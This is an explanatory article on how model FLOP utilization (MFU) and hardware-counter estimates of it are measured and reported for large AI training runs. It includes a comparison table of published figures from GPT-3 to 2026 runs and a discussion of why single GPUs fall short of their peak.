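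Pedersen and colleagues saw a similar effect while training a mixture-of-experts model for 711 hours on 6,144 GB200 GPUs, using a mixture of 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit formats. During several periods of debugging, the team used only the 16-bit format. Each GPU's FLOP/s stayed roughly constant, but the reported MFU rose because the effective peak fell. The paper shows MFU only relative to its average, so the size of the jump is unclear. As an example with invented numbers, a GPU that performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s has an MFU of 30% against a mixed-format peak of 3,333 trillion and 40% against a 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion.

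Anyone watching only the MFU might have thought that the switch had improved the run. With a fixed 16-bit peak, the figure would have stayed level and reflected the speed better, so a fixed peak is better for comparing how fast runs are. But a level figure would not have shown that the faster formats were giving this run little or no extra speed. An effective peak is better for judging how much more speed the hardware could provide.

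### Which steps and which seconds

Training speed varies from step to step, so MFU also depends on which steps an author times. Suppose most steps take 10 seconds and the MFU at that speed is 40%. If the fastest step takes 9.5 seconds, the author could report a best MFU of 42.1%. If one step in ten takes 60 seconds because the software saves a copy of the model, the mean step time is 15 seconds and the MFU is 26.7%. The median step time is still 10 seconds, so an author who uses it can still report 40%.

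Benchmarks usually skip the start of a run, when the software is still compiling code and setting aside memory. *CCL-Bench 1.0* asks for at least five steps after five warm-up steps, and Hu takes the median over steps 40 to 100. *EvoSkillRec* (2026), a paper on designing recommendation systems, uses 30 warm-up steps and then times 150 steps in three windows, taking the slowest GPU in each window and including data-loading time. It accepts a result only if the MFU varies little between the windows. These are good ways to measure what a system can do, but a few minutes of smooth running can't show how it will perform over several weeks.

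Authors can also time only part of each step. The small open-source trainer described in Forgather's *training performance metrics* times only the forward and backward passes, so its MFU excludes the time spent on the parameter update, data loading and evaluation. This may make little difference for a large run with an efficient update. DeepSeek-V3's update took 0.29 of the 19.926 seconds in each step, and leaving it out would raise the MFU from 43.7% to 44.4%. The MFU of a run that often waits for data could rise much more.

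Beam's developers give two MFU figures for pretraining, 21% in steady state and 18% averaged over all executed steps. The average is lower because the cluster was slow to return to full speed after each restart, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal MFU.

Neither figure includes time when no training step was running. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs by the 6ND rule. Its 6,144 GPUs would have needed 2.8 days for this at peak speed. Pretraining lasted 21.9 days, including 1.7 days when the cluster was doing other work, so utilization over the whole period was about 13%. All three figures are correct, but the 21% shows how well the software runs, while the 13% is more useful for estimating how long a cluster will be occupied.

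### What a report has to state

Beam's report is unusually clear about its method. It counts six operations per active parameter, including the output layer but not the input embeddings, and excludes recomputation. It states that it omits attention and explains how much the omission matters in pretraining. It names the exact GPU version used for its peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, which is a tenth below the GB200's 2,500 trillion, and gives the period each MFU figure covers.

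The developers later trained Beam on longer sequences, and the median MFU was 13.7% with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. They don't report attention's share of the computation in those stages. Some of the fall could be due to attention work that the formula leaves out, rather than to the GPUs being less busy.

These details allow a rough comparison. DeepSeek-V3's 43.7% is nearly 23 points above Beam's 21%. Excluding attention from both calculations lowers DeepSeek's figure to about 34% and the gap to 13 points. The comparison still overstates DeepSeek's relative efficiency because both figures use a 16-bit peak, but DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in the faster FP8 format while Beam ran mainly in 16-bit.

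To make such a comparison possible, a report needs to state at least:

- the number and exact type of chips, and the tokens per second that each one processed
- the FLOPs per token, with the sequence length and the treatment of attention, embeddings, inactive experts and recomputation
- the peak speed per chip and its number format, or the share of FLOPs in each format if the run mixed several
- the steps and the parts of each step that the authors timed, and whether the result is a best value, a median or a mean

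Tokens per second is the most valuable of these and the easiest to publish. If the model's dimensions are also public, anyone can recalculate the MFU under whichever convention they prefer.

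## Can utilization be measured from the hardware instead?

Calculating MFU accurately requires a correct count of the model's operations, and engineers have to write a new counting formula for each new kind of model. NVIDIA's *nemo_automodel.components.utils.flops_utils*, a documentation page for its training software, lists more than twenty such formulas, for model families such as DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

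A small naming mismatch can make the FLOP count badly wrong. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Its configuration file lists the number of experts per token as "num_experts_per_token", but NVIDIA's general formula looked for "num_experts_per_tok". The software therefore treated K3 as a model without experts and counted well under half of its real FLOPs, so any MFU based on that count would also have been less than half the correct value. NVIDIA has since written a separate formula for K3.

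*FlopCounterMode*, a tool in the widely used model-training library PyTorch, automates part of the work. As a program runs, the tool counts the FLOPs in each operation by applying a stored formula to the sizes of the matrices involved. An operation without a formula adds nothing to the total unless PyTorch can break it down into operations that have one, so the count for a model with unusual operations may again be too low.

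GPUs have built-in counters that record how busy their circuits are. Pedersen and colleagues combined two of these counters into an estimate of utilization that requires no knowledge of the model. They wanted to avoid mistakes and to cover more jobs, since only about 20% of the workloads they reviewed on a group of NVIDIA's internal clusters reported an MFU.

### The "GPU utilization" on a monitoring screen

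Most monitoring tools show a percentage called GPU utilization, which NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines as the percentage of time in which at least one kernel, a program running on the GPU, was executing. A job that uses only one of an A100's 108 processors can therefore show 100% utilization while more than 99% of the chip does nothing. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) demonstrated this in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* by running an endless loop on different numbers of the processors.

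The same thing happens in real training runs. *GPU Utilization is a Misleading Metric* (Baviskar, 2025) describes a company whose GPUs showed 100% utilization while it trained a language model at an MFU of about 20%. Engineers merged several small operations into single kernels, so data moved to and from memory less often, and changed how they split the model among GPUs. MFU rose to 38%, but GPU utilization couldn't rise because it was already at its maximum. Baviskar also reports a fourfold speedup, but the change in MFU explains only a 1.9-fold speedup if the model and the chips stayed the same.

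NVIDIA calls the processors streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Its monitoring software for data centres, DCGM, reports a finer measure called SM activity. NVIDIA's guide *Profiling* defines this as the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all SMs. The endless loop on one of 108 SMs would score 0.9%. However, threads waiting for data from memory also count as active, so NVIDIA considers a value of at least 80% necessary but not sufficient for effective use of a GPU.

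In NVIDIA's profiler Nsight Compute, "SM utilization" instead measures roughly how close the SMs' circuits come to their peak throughput. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) warns that this metric does not directly measure useful matrix multiplication, and proposes replacing it with eight separate measures.

The counter closest to MFU is tensor activity, the share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were working. CoreWeave's *Measure MFU and job performance* treats it as an upper bound on MFU, since idle tensor cores do no useful matrix arithmetic. The bound holds only if the MFU calculation uses the peak for the number format in use. An MFU that compares 4-bit work with a 16-bit peak, as Hu's 87.74% did, can exceed tensor activity.

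### From busy cycles to FLOP/s

A tensor core can perform a fixed number of FLOPs per cycle in a given format, so the share of active cycles is roughly the share of the possible FLOPs per cycle that the chip performed:

tensor activity ≈ actual FLOPs per cycle / peak FLOPs per cycle

MFU compares rates per second, though, and a GPU running below its maximum clock speed has fewer cycles per second in which to work. Multiplying by the ratio of the actual clock speed to the maximum corrects for this:

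**TFU = tensor activity × (actual clock / maximum clock)**

The result is an estimate of actual FLOP/s divided by peak FLOP/s. Pedersen and colleagues named it overall FLOP utilization (OFU) in a May 2026 paper. NVIDIA called the same measure Tensor FLOP utilization (TFU) in a December 2026 post.

Suppose the tensor cores of an H100 are active in 40% of cycles and the clock averages 1,464 MHz. Tensor cores can run at up to 1,830 MHz in the usual training formats, so TFU is 0.40 × 0.80, or 32%. Other parts of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz, and mistakenly dividing by that number would give 29.6%.

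Tensor activity alone is not enough to measure utilization. In an example from NVIDIA's guide to the counters, a test program kept an A100's tensor cores active for about 93% of cycles, but the chip reached only about 253 trillion FLOP/s, or 81% of its 16-bit peak. A clock running about 13% below its maximum would explain the difference.

TFU can be calculated without knowing the peak FLOP/s or the number format, because a cycle counts as active whether the tensor cores are multiplying 4-bit or 16-bit numbers. In a run that mixes formats, TFU is equivalent to MFU based on the effective peak and can mislead in the same way. For example, TFU and the reported MFU both rose during the 16-bit debugging periods of NVIDIA's 6,144-GPU run.

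The clock reading adds some noise. DCGM averages tensor activity over a window of up to 30 seconds but reads the clock at a single instant, and the clock can change by hundreds of megahertz several times a second. Averaging many readings removes most of this noise. In 50-minute tests on a GB200, readings every 30 seconds kept the sampling error within about 0.2 percentage points.

### Recomputation and padding

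The tensor cores are just as active when they repeat a calculation as when they do it for the first time, so TFU is closer to HFU than to MFU. Pedersen and colleagues describe an eight-billion-parameter model for generating images and video, which NVIDIA trained on 256 GB200 GPUs. The training software reported an MFU of 26%, while TFU was 34%. The software was recomputing the whole forward pass, which its MFU formula didn't count.

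MFU excludes recomputation by definition, so the original 26% was the correct MFU. Pedersen and colleagues treat the omission of the extra pass as an error and say that MFU rose to 33% once the formula included it, but that figure is the HFU.

TFU also includes padding. To multiply matrices, a GPU divides the output into rectangular tiles of a fixed size. If the tiles don't fit exactly, it pads the last ones with zeros and calculates them in full. With 256 × 160 tiles, for example, a 4,096 × 4,096 output matrix needs 16 tiles in one direction and 25.6 in the other. The GPU calculates 26, which cover 4,160 columns instead of 4,096, so it performs 1.6% more operations than the model requires.

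Pedersen and colleagues measured the overhead for square matrices with sides of at least 4,096. It averaged 2% to 3% when the sides were multiples of 128, with a worst case of about 9%, and around 5% for arbitrary sizes, with a worst case of about 12%. The overhead could exceed 50% for matrices with sides below 512, which are rare in the training of large models.

For other reasons, some programs calculate more than a model needs. In DeepSeek-V4.1, a small component scores earlier parts of the text to decide which ones attention should use. NVIDIA's software calculates a full block of these scores and then masks some. Its FLOP formula leaves out the masked scores because the model doesn't need them, but the hardware still calculates them.

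All these extras push TFU above MFU, so a TFU somewhat higher than the reported MFU is normal. An MFU well above TFU suggests that the FLOP formula is wrong or that the MFU was calculated from the peak throughput of a slower number format.

### Tests on single multiplications

Pedersen and colleagues first tested TFU on matrix multiplications, where the required number of FLOPs is known exactly. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes in each of seven combinations of GPU and number format, each for five minutes. They compared TFU with the utilization calculated from the measured speed, then counted the padding with a profiler and corrected for it. TF32 in the table is a reduced-precision format for multiplying 32-bit numbers.

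| GPU and format | Mean error before correction (points) | Mean error after correction (points) | Corrected results within 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.90 | 0.06 | 100% |
| H100, TF32 | 3.46 | 0.50 | 99% |
| H100, FP8 | 1.58 | 0.07 | 100% |
| GB200, FP16 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 100% |
| GB200, TF32 | 2.10 | 1.03 | 100% |
| GB200, FP8 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GB200, NVFP4 | 1.21 | 1.15 | 95% |

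On the H100, padding explains nearly all of the error in the 16-bit and 8-bit formats. On the GB200, correcting for padding made little difference except in TF32, and the corrected figures were about a percentage point too low. Pedersen and colleagues suspect that reading the counters 10,000 times a second caused the low readings.

The corrected results are more accurate than an operator can expect in daily use, because the correction requires a separate profiler run for each multiplication. Without the correction, the share of results within two points ranged from 44% for TF32 on the H100 to 96% for FP8 on the GB200. The test was also simpler than a training job, in which GPUs exchange data and switch between many kinds of operations.

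### Tests on training jobs, and two miscounts

The next comparison covered 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s over two weeks in 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 GPUs. All used Megatron-LM, which supplied the FLOP counts for their MFU. The averages were almost identical, at 25.1% for MFU and 25.0% for TFU, but on individual jobs the two measures differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points, and their correlation was only 0.53.

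A group of jobs on 288 GPUs stood out, with a mean difference of 18 points. One job, for a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, had a reported MFU of 54.27% but a TFU of 25.58%. Its MFU made it look like one of the most efficient jobs on NVIDIA's clusters.

The cause was that the model, unusually, compressed each token's representation from 2,048 numbers to 512 before sending it to the experts. The experts' matrices were therefore a quarter of the size that Megatron-LM's formula assumed, so its total FLOP count was about three times too high. With the correct formula, the MFU was 18.45%.

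The corrected MFU is still seven points below TFU. Padding in large matrices would account for only a point or so of that gap. Full recomputation could account for about six, but Pedersen and colleagues don't say whether the job used it. The counters exposed the threefold error, but replacing the reported MFU with TFU would still have overstated the job's useful work by more than a third.

The second miscount affected an eight-billion-parameter model that combined attention layers, expert layers and Mamba layers. Mamba layers carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every pair of tokens. Megatron-LM counted every layer as if it contained attention and an ordinary feedforward block, so it reported an MFU of 24.51% when TFU was 15.56%. After engineers corrected the formula, runs of a similar model on 1,536 GPUs reported an MFU of 17.8% to 18.0%, with TFU at 18.5% to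 18.7%.

Leaving out the 82 jobs with these two errors raises the correlation from 0.53 to 0.78. The exclusion is justified because the engineers found specific mistakes in the software, although removing the cases that disagree most would improve any correlation.

The data from Pedersen and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that large differences consistently came from wrong FLOP formulas. Even without the 82 jobs, about one in six of the remaining jobs differed by more than 10 points. The 48 jobs on 16 GPUs differed by 12.2 points on average, and the paper doesn't explain why. Number formats may explain some of the gaps, because the reported MFU always used the 16-bit peak, so any job that ran in FP8 would have a higher MFU than TFU. Agreement was much better for large jobs, with a mean difference below five points in every group with 768 or more GPUs.

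TFU and MFU matched most closely in the 6,144-GPU run, where the formula accounted for mixed number formats. Their correlation was 0.72 from moment to moment and 0.98 when both were averaged over each of the run's 174 jobs. The job averages differed by less than one point on average. Because all 174 jobs came from one training run, this shows that TFU can track MFU closely on a well-understood model, but it is weaker evidence for unfamiliar models. NVIDIA staff ran all these tests, mostly on the company's internal jobs.

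### Slow for what reason, and who can look

A low TFU shows that a job is slow but not why. According to NVIDIA, a tensor activity of 20% could mean that a fifth of the SMs are fully busy, that all of them are busy a fifth of the time, or some combination. Other counters can narrow down the cause. CoreWeave tells customers that high GPU utilization with low tensor activity usually means the workload needs tuning. If GPU utilization and the storage read rate are both low, the GPUs are probably waiting for training data.

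Finding the exact cause usually takes a profiler, which records what each kernel does. Profilers slow a program down, so engineers use them for short tests instead of constant monitoring. NVIDIA's profilers also need the same hardware counters as DCGM, so an operator has to pause DCGM's monitoring while they run. For the robotics model, researchers noticed a low TFU on a dashboard and then found the forgotten debugging option in a profiler trace.

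TFU can also miss a real improvement, because it counts repeated work in full. Korthikanti and colleagues' selective recomputation sped up training but left HFU almost the same, and it would probably have changed TFU little too.

Reading the counters requires administrator privileges on the machine, so outsiders can't check an operator's measurements. The operator can measure every job this way without changing any training code. Outsiders can work out MFU from a published training speed, but they can learn TFU only if the operator releases it.

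## What utilization have large training runs reported?

Outsiders can't measure utilization directly, so they depend on the figures that developers choose to publish. Published figures for pretraining range from about 18% to 60%. Most figures for very large runs are between 30% and 46%, and they have not clearly risen since 2020.

### From GPT-3 to Llama 3.1

Most of the early figures come from Google, which calculated the MFU of several older models for its 2022 paper on PaLM and lists the results in its TPU v4 note. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained on NVIDIA V100 GPUs, reached 21%. Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, reached 32% on 4,096 TPU v3 chips. Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, reached 30% on 2,240 A100s. PaLM reached 46%, the highest of the four, helped by its parallel layers.

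Two years later, Meta reported 38% to 43% utilization for Llama 3.1 405B, depending on the configuration. It trained the model on up to 16,384 H100s in 16-bit format. Like the four older models, Llama 3.1 is dense, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the large models that followed are mixtures of experts.

### Large runs in 2025 and 2026

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Meta trained its next large model, Llama 4 Behemoth (288 billion active parameters), in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion FLOP/s per GPU. It gives no utilization percentage, but if the GPUs were H100s, as seems likely, that speed is 39% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak. Llama 3.1's range works out to 376 to 425 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, so Meta got about the same speed from each chip as before, although FP8 has twice the peak. Behemoth's mixture-of-experts design and a cluster twice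 as large probably offset the gain from FP8.

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that the model's training MFU was 39% or 44%, depending on how attention FLOPs are counted. During the timed steps, training ran at 272.8 billion tokens per day, or about 1,540 tokens per second on each GPU.

Huawei trained its 718-billion-parameter Pangu Ultra MoE on about 6,000 of its own Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports an MFU of 30.0%, compared with 18.9% for an earlier setup on about 4,000 chips. Total speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens per second, an increase of about 60% per chip, which matches the rise in MFU. Utilization can therefore rise as a cluster grows if engineers also improve the software. Huawei credits several changes, including better overlap of data transfers with calculation and more even distribution of work among the experts.

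Another Chinese developer, Meituan, trained a video model with about 13 billion parameters. *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) puts its MFU at 33% to 38%.

Some smaller projects report much lower figures. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes further training of two small Qwen3 models on Turkish legal text, using up to 400 H100s. The median MFU was between 18.7% and 20.7%, excluding time spent saving and testing the models. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes a model trained on up to 512 GPUs, reports an average MFU of about 21% over a 23-day phase of training.

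The highest figure is for a small model too. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports about 585 trillion FLOP/s per GPU for a mathematics and search model on H100s, or around 60% of the 16-bit peak. But the run used FP8, and its MFU would be 30% against the 8-bit peak. The developers estimate that FP8 and the related software changes made training about 1.5 times as fast. Without that gain, the speed would have been about 390 trillion FLOP/s, or 39% of the 16-bit peak, which is close to Llama 3.1's utilization. The figure also depends on how the software counted attention, because many of the model's layers use sliding-window attention.

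NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports how fast the company's software trained DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B in tests on its newer chips. It gives FLOP/s and tokens per second but no MFU for these tests, so the percentages in the table below are calculated from the speeds.

### The reported figures

The table gives MFU as a share of the 16-bit peak wherever the developer's choice of peak is known, even if the run used FP8. An asterisk marks a percentage calculated from a published speed. Most of the speeds per chip are MFU multiplied by the manufacturer's peak, which is 125 trillion FLOP/s for the V100, 123 trillion for the TPU v3 and 275 trillion for the TPU v4.

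| Model (developer) | Year | Chips | Number format | MFU | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Run or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (OpenAI) | 2020 | V100 | 16-bit | 21% | 26 | Run |
| Gopher 280B (DeepMind) | 2021 | 4,096 TPU v3 | 16-bit | 32% | 39 | Run |
| Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (Microsoft and NVIDIA) | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 30% | 94 | Run |
| PaLM 540B (Google) | 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 46% | 127 | Run |
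| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | Up to 16,384 H100 | 16-bit | 38–43% | 376–425 | Run |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2025 | 2,048 H800 | Mostly FP8 | 39–44% | 385–432 | Run, timed steps |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | 32,000, probably H100 | FP8 | 39%* | 390 | Run |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (Huawei) | 2025 | About 6,000 Ascend | 16-bit | 30% | – | Run |
| LongCat-Video (Meituan) | 2025 | – | – | 33–38% | – | Run |
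| Mecellem, 1.7B and 4B | 2026 | Up to 400 H100 | 16-bit | 19–21% | 185–205 | Run |
| EngGPT2 | 2026 | Up to 512 GPUs | – | 21% | – | Run |
| 8B image and video model (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 256 GB200 | – | 26% | – | Run |
| ZGCM-1 | 2026 | H100 | FP8 | 60% | 585 | Run |
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 2026 | 6,144 GB300 | 16-bit | 21% | 473 | Run |
| Megatron-LM, 1.7B to 1T (NVIDIA) | 2021 | 32 to 3,072 A100 | 16-bit | 32–39% | 100–122 | Test |
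| 530B model (NVIDIA) | 2022 | 2,240 A100 | 16-bit | 42–54% | 131–169 | Test |
| 18B to 1T models (Google) | 2022 | 64 to 2,048 TPU v4 | 16-bit | 44–56% | 121–154 | Test |
| Qwen3-235B (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 256 H100 | 16-bit | 32%* | 320 | Test |
| Qwen3-235B (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 256 GB200 | 16-bit | 30%* | 750 | Test |
| DeepSeek-V3 (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 1,024 H100 | FP8 | 37%* | 368 | Test |
| DeepSeek-V3 (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 256 GB200 | FP8 | 42%* | 1,048 | Test |
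| DeepSeek-V3 (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 256 GB300 | FP8 | 49–55%* | 1,233 | Test |

The last row has a range because the 16-bit peak differs between versions of the chip. The lower value uses a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s, and the higher one uses the 2,250 trillion that Beam's developers give for their version.

### The same percentage on different chips

GPT-3 and Beam were both trained at an MFU of 21%, but each of Beam's GPUs did about 18 times as much useful arithmetic per second because its peak was 2,250 trillion FLOP/s, compared with 125 trillion for each of GPT-3's.

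Beam's MFU was lower than Llama 3.1's 38% to 43%, but its GPUs have a higher peak and each did at least a similar amount of work per second. At 21% of a 2,250 trillion FLOP/s peak, each GPU performed about 470 trillion FLOP/s, which would be 48% of an H100's 16-bit peak. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives an average of 18% over all executed steps, or about 405 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, which is within Llama 3.1's range. Whether this was a good use of money depends on the prices of the two chips, which MFU doesn't include.

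Beam and Llama 3.1 are very different models, so part of the gap in MFU is not due to the chips. NVIDIA's tests of Qwen3-235B are a cleaner comparison because they used the same model, number of GPUs, sequence length and 16-bit format on both chips. An H100 processed 2,132 tokens per second and a GB200 processed 5,100, about 2.4 times as many. The slower H100 still had a slightly higher MFU, 32% compared with 30%, because the GB200's peak FLOP/s is 2.5 times as high.

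Training runs on different manufacturers' chips can differ far more in speed than in utilization. The 30% utilization of Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE isn't very far below DeepSeek-V3's 39% to 44%, and the two models are similar in total size. But Huawei's cluster processed only about 240 tokens per second on each chip, less than a sixth of DeepSeek's speed. Differences between the models and their training sequences explain some of that gap, and the lower peak speed of Huawei's chips explains much of the rest.

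Changing the number format has a similar effect to changing the chip. When NVIDIA switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic on GB200s, both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B ran about 22% faster. But the chip's peak throughput is twice as high in 8-bit, so DeepSeek-V3's MFU would fall from 34% to 21% if it were calculated against the 8-bit peak.

Training in 4-bit formats makes MFU hard to compare even between neighbouring chips in the same product line. The 4-bit peak of a GB200 is twice its 8-bit peak, but on a GB300 it is three times as high, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). A 4-bit run that achieves 1,500 trillion FLOP/s on each GPU would have an MFU of 15% on a GB200 and 10% on a GB300, or 60% on either if calculated from the 16-bit peak of 2,500 trillion. This is already a practical problem, because NVIDIA trained its large Nemotron 3 Ultra model mainly in the 4-bit NVFP4 format. *Nemotron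 3 Ultra* (2026) calls the run the largest demonstration so far of stable and accurate training of this kind. The developers kept the last 15% of the network and some other parts in higher precision, so no single peak would suit the whole run.

Comparing tokens per second on the same model avoids most of these problems. NVIDIA's test of DeepSeek-V3 on H100s processed 1,412 tokens per second per GPU. DeepSeek's own software processed about 1,540 on H800s, which have the same peak FLOP/s, so it was about 9% faster. The published FLOP/s, 432 trillion for DeepSeek and 368 trillion for NVIDIA, would put DeepSeek's lead at 17%, because the two companies count operations differently.

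These differences matter when researchers pick a typical value. *Dion3* (2026), a paper on a method for updating a model's parameters, assumes what it calls a typical utilization of 40% for a mixture-of-experts model the size of Kimi K2, with about a trillion parameters, on H100s in 16-bit format. The table only partly supports this figure, which looks a little high for a 16-bit run. DeepSeek-V3 and Behemoth reached about 40% of the 16-bit peak, but with the help of FP8. The only large mixture-of-experts model in the table that ran in 16-bit format on H100s is Qwen3-235B, which reached 32% in a well-tuned test.

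### Tests and real runs

NVIDIA's 2022 test on 2,240 A100s matched the Megatron-Turing NLG training run in model size and number of GPUs. MFU was 30% in the training run and 42% to 54% in the test, depending on the amount of recomputation. Later software and different batch sizes probably explain part of the gap, but tests also leave out some of what slows a real run.

In a real mixture-of-experts model, the router may send many tokens to one expert and few to another, which leaves the GPUs holding the less popular experts idle. In its 2026 tests, NVIDIA forced the router to spread tokens evenly and chose the best settings it could find for each test. Google's TPU v4 tests used synthetic text and did not train the models to completion. These results show what the hardware can do under good conditions, though that doesn't make them wrong.

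A developer can exceed the speed a manufacturer reaches in its own tests. DeepSeek beat NVIDIA's training speed on DeepSeek-V3 with twice as many GPUs and slower links between them, although its figure, like NVIDIA's, comes from timed steps and excludes any time lost to breakdowns.

### Which figures developers publish

Companies have a reason to publish their MFU if they have tuned their software well, and can leave it out if a run went badly. Nobody knows how much this skews the published figures upward, because measuring it would require the unpublished ones. Huawei's engineers raised the MFU of Pangu Ultra MoE from 19% to the 30% in the table by improving the software, which gives some idea of how large the effect could be. For a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) highlights a 35% relative increase in MFU, which could mean going from 20% to 27% or from 40% to 54%.

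Developers can also choose which part of a run to quote. EngGPT2 averaged 21% but peaked at 31% in its most efficient stretches, and a less careful report might have given only the peak.

Some developers do publish unflattering numbers, however, such as Beam's 18%, Mecellem's 19% and EngGPT2's 21%. The bias towards good figures is probably real but not overwhelming, at least among developers who release their models openly and want others to learn from their reports.

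Nearly all the reported figures are for pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. EngGPT2's MFU fell to about 14% during training on longer sequences and to about 8% in the next stage, which used only 64 GPUs. After that it stayed well below 10%. The developers put the last stage at 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP over 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 25 trillion FLOP/s per GPU.

Utilization can rise with longer sequences. In NVIDIA's tests of Qwen3-235B on GB300s, lengthening the sequences from 4,096 to 131,072 tokens raised the speed from 974 trillion to 1,150 trillion FLOP/s per GPU, because attention runs efficiently on these chips. Tokens per second fell by three quarters, since each token needed about five times as many operations. EngGPT2's developers attribute their lower figure to both the longer sequences and reduced parallel efficiency.

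Published MFU figures can leave out much of the computing used to train a model, as Beam's do. After pretraining Beam, Reflection AI spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. This stage used around 10,500 GPUs and more than twice as many GPU-days as pretraining. The table of MFU figures in Beam's report covers pretraining and the long-context stages but not reinforcement learning. MFU would describe only a small part of the reinforcement learning work, because about four to five GPUs were generating attempts at any time for each one updating the model.

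### What the leading laboratories disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have published an MFU for any of their current frontier models. The table contains only one OpenAI model, from 2020, and Google calculated its MFU. Google's most recent entries are from 2022, and Anthropic has none. The table omits the 11% reported for xAI because it is an average over a whole fleet of chips, not the MFU of one training run.

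Amazon's Trainium chips are missing too. Amazon trained its Nova models on Trainium1 chips as well as A100s and H100s. For efficiency, *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) highlights goodput, the share of time spent on useful training steps, with weekly averages of up to 97%. A run with 97% goodput could have an MFU of 20% or 50%. Training may also be only a small part of what customers do with these chips. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, write that Anthropic uses Trainium2 and Trainium3 to serve its models and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, and that the chips have historically been less suitable for training research.

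Developers of open models often disclose too little as well. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models against 24 criteria for transparency about pretraining. Only two met the criterion for disclosing the compute used in the final training run, and only two met the criterion for disclosing how long development took. Some others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget but didn't explain the figure well enough to meet the compute criterion.

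Islam and Zaman compared each release with the previous one in the same family and found ten cases where a model lost credit on a compute criterion and six where it gained credit. OLMo 3, from a series known for its openness, gained credit for describing its hardware but lost the credit OLMo 2 had earned for reporting its final training compute. Outsiders need both the hardware description and the training compute to calculate a run's average utilization.

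The sample is therefore weakest for the models people most want to know about. The published figures don't show whether the leading laboratories achieve higher or lower utilization than the runs in the table. It could be higher, because they have more engineers and more to gain from a few extra percentage points, or lower, because they run larger clusters and move to new chips first.

### Has utilization risen?

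Epoch AI estimated that utilization rose by a factor of 1.1 per year (90% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.2) among the 22 models for which it had a figure. That would account for about 7% of the growth in leading models' training compute, far less than faster chips, larger clusters or longer runs. Epoch AI left utilization out of its main analysis of that growth because the sample was small and the trend slight.

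Small yearly gains add up, though, so recent runs are a reasonable test for them. Growth of 10% per year from GPT-3's 21% in 2020 would give 37% in 2026. Several recent runs are near 37%, and several are far below it. The same growth from PaLM's 46% in 2022 would give 67%, more than any run in the table has reached.

Fitting a constant yearly growth rate to all 14 real runs avoids having to choose a starting point. Using the midpoint of each range gives a factor of 1.00 per year, or no growth (90% interval about 0.92 to 1.08). Fitting only the nine runs that remain without the smaller ones and ZGCM-1, whose cluster size is unclear, gives 1.02 (about 0.93 to 1.12). Both intervals overlap with Epoch AI's, so the table doesn't rule out a slow rise, but it doesn't support one either.

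This test measures the three FP8 runs against the 16-bit peak, which biases the trend upward. If those three are measured against the 8-bit peak instead, the fit over all 14 runs shows a decline of about 4% per year.

Utilization may well be rising for any given model on any given chip, even though the average over new runs is flat. The GPT-3 benchmark results from 2024 show how much software improvements can raise utilization on the same chips, but the models and chips behind the real runs keep changing. The runs from 2020 to 2022 trained dense models in 16-bit format, while most of the large runs since 2025 have trained mixtures of experts, often in FP8 and on chips with much higher peak throughput. The later rows also include small projects of a kind that the early rows don't.

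## Why can a single accelerator not sustain its advertised peak?

A single GPU falls well short of its peak even though it never has to wait for another chip. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* covers almost 3,000 training runs on single GPUs of six types. MFU was around 1% with one sequence per batch and 28% to 44% with 128. These runs used small models and slow attention code, so a well-tuned run can do better, but part of the loss comes from the chip itself.

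### Power and heat

NVIDIA's peak for the H100 is based on the tensor cores running at 1,830 MHz. Pedersen and colleagues had an H100 repeatedly multiply two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices in 16-bit format and read its clock 1,000 times a second. The clock ranged from about 1,201 to 1,558 MHz and averaged 1,352 MHz, or 74% of 1,830 MHz. At that average, the chip can't exceed about 731 trillion FLOP/s, which is 74% of its peak, even if every tensor core works on every cycle.

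An accelerator can't sustain its advertised peak because its electrical power is limited, to 700 watts for the standard H100. Large matrix multiplications switch so many transistors that the chip soon reaches this limit. A regulator then lowers the voltage and the clock speed, as *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* explains. The power used to switch transistors rises with the clock speed and with the square of the voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, slowing the clock by 10% cuts that power by about 27%.

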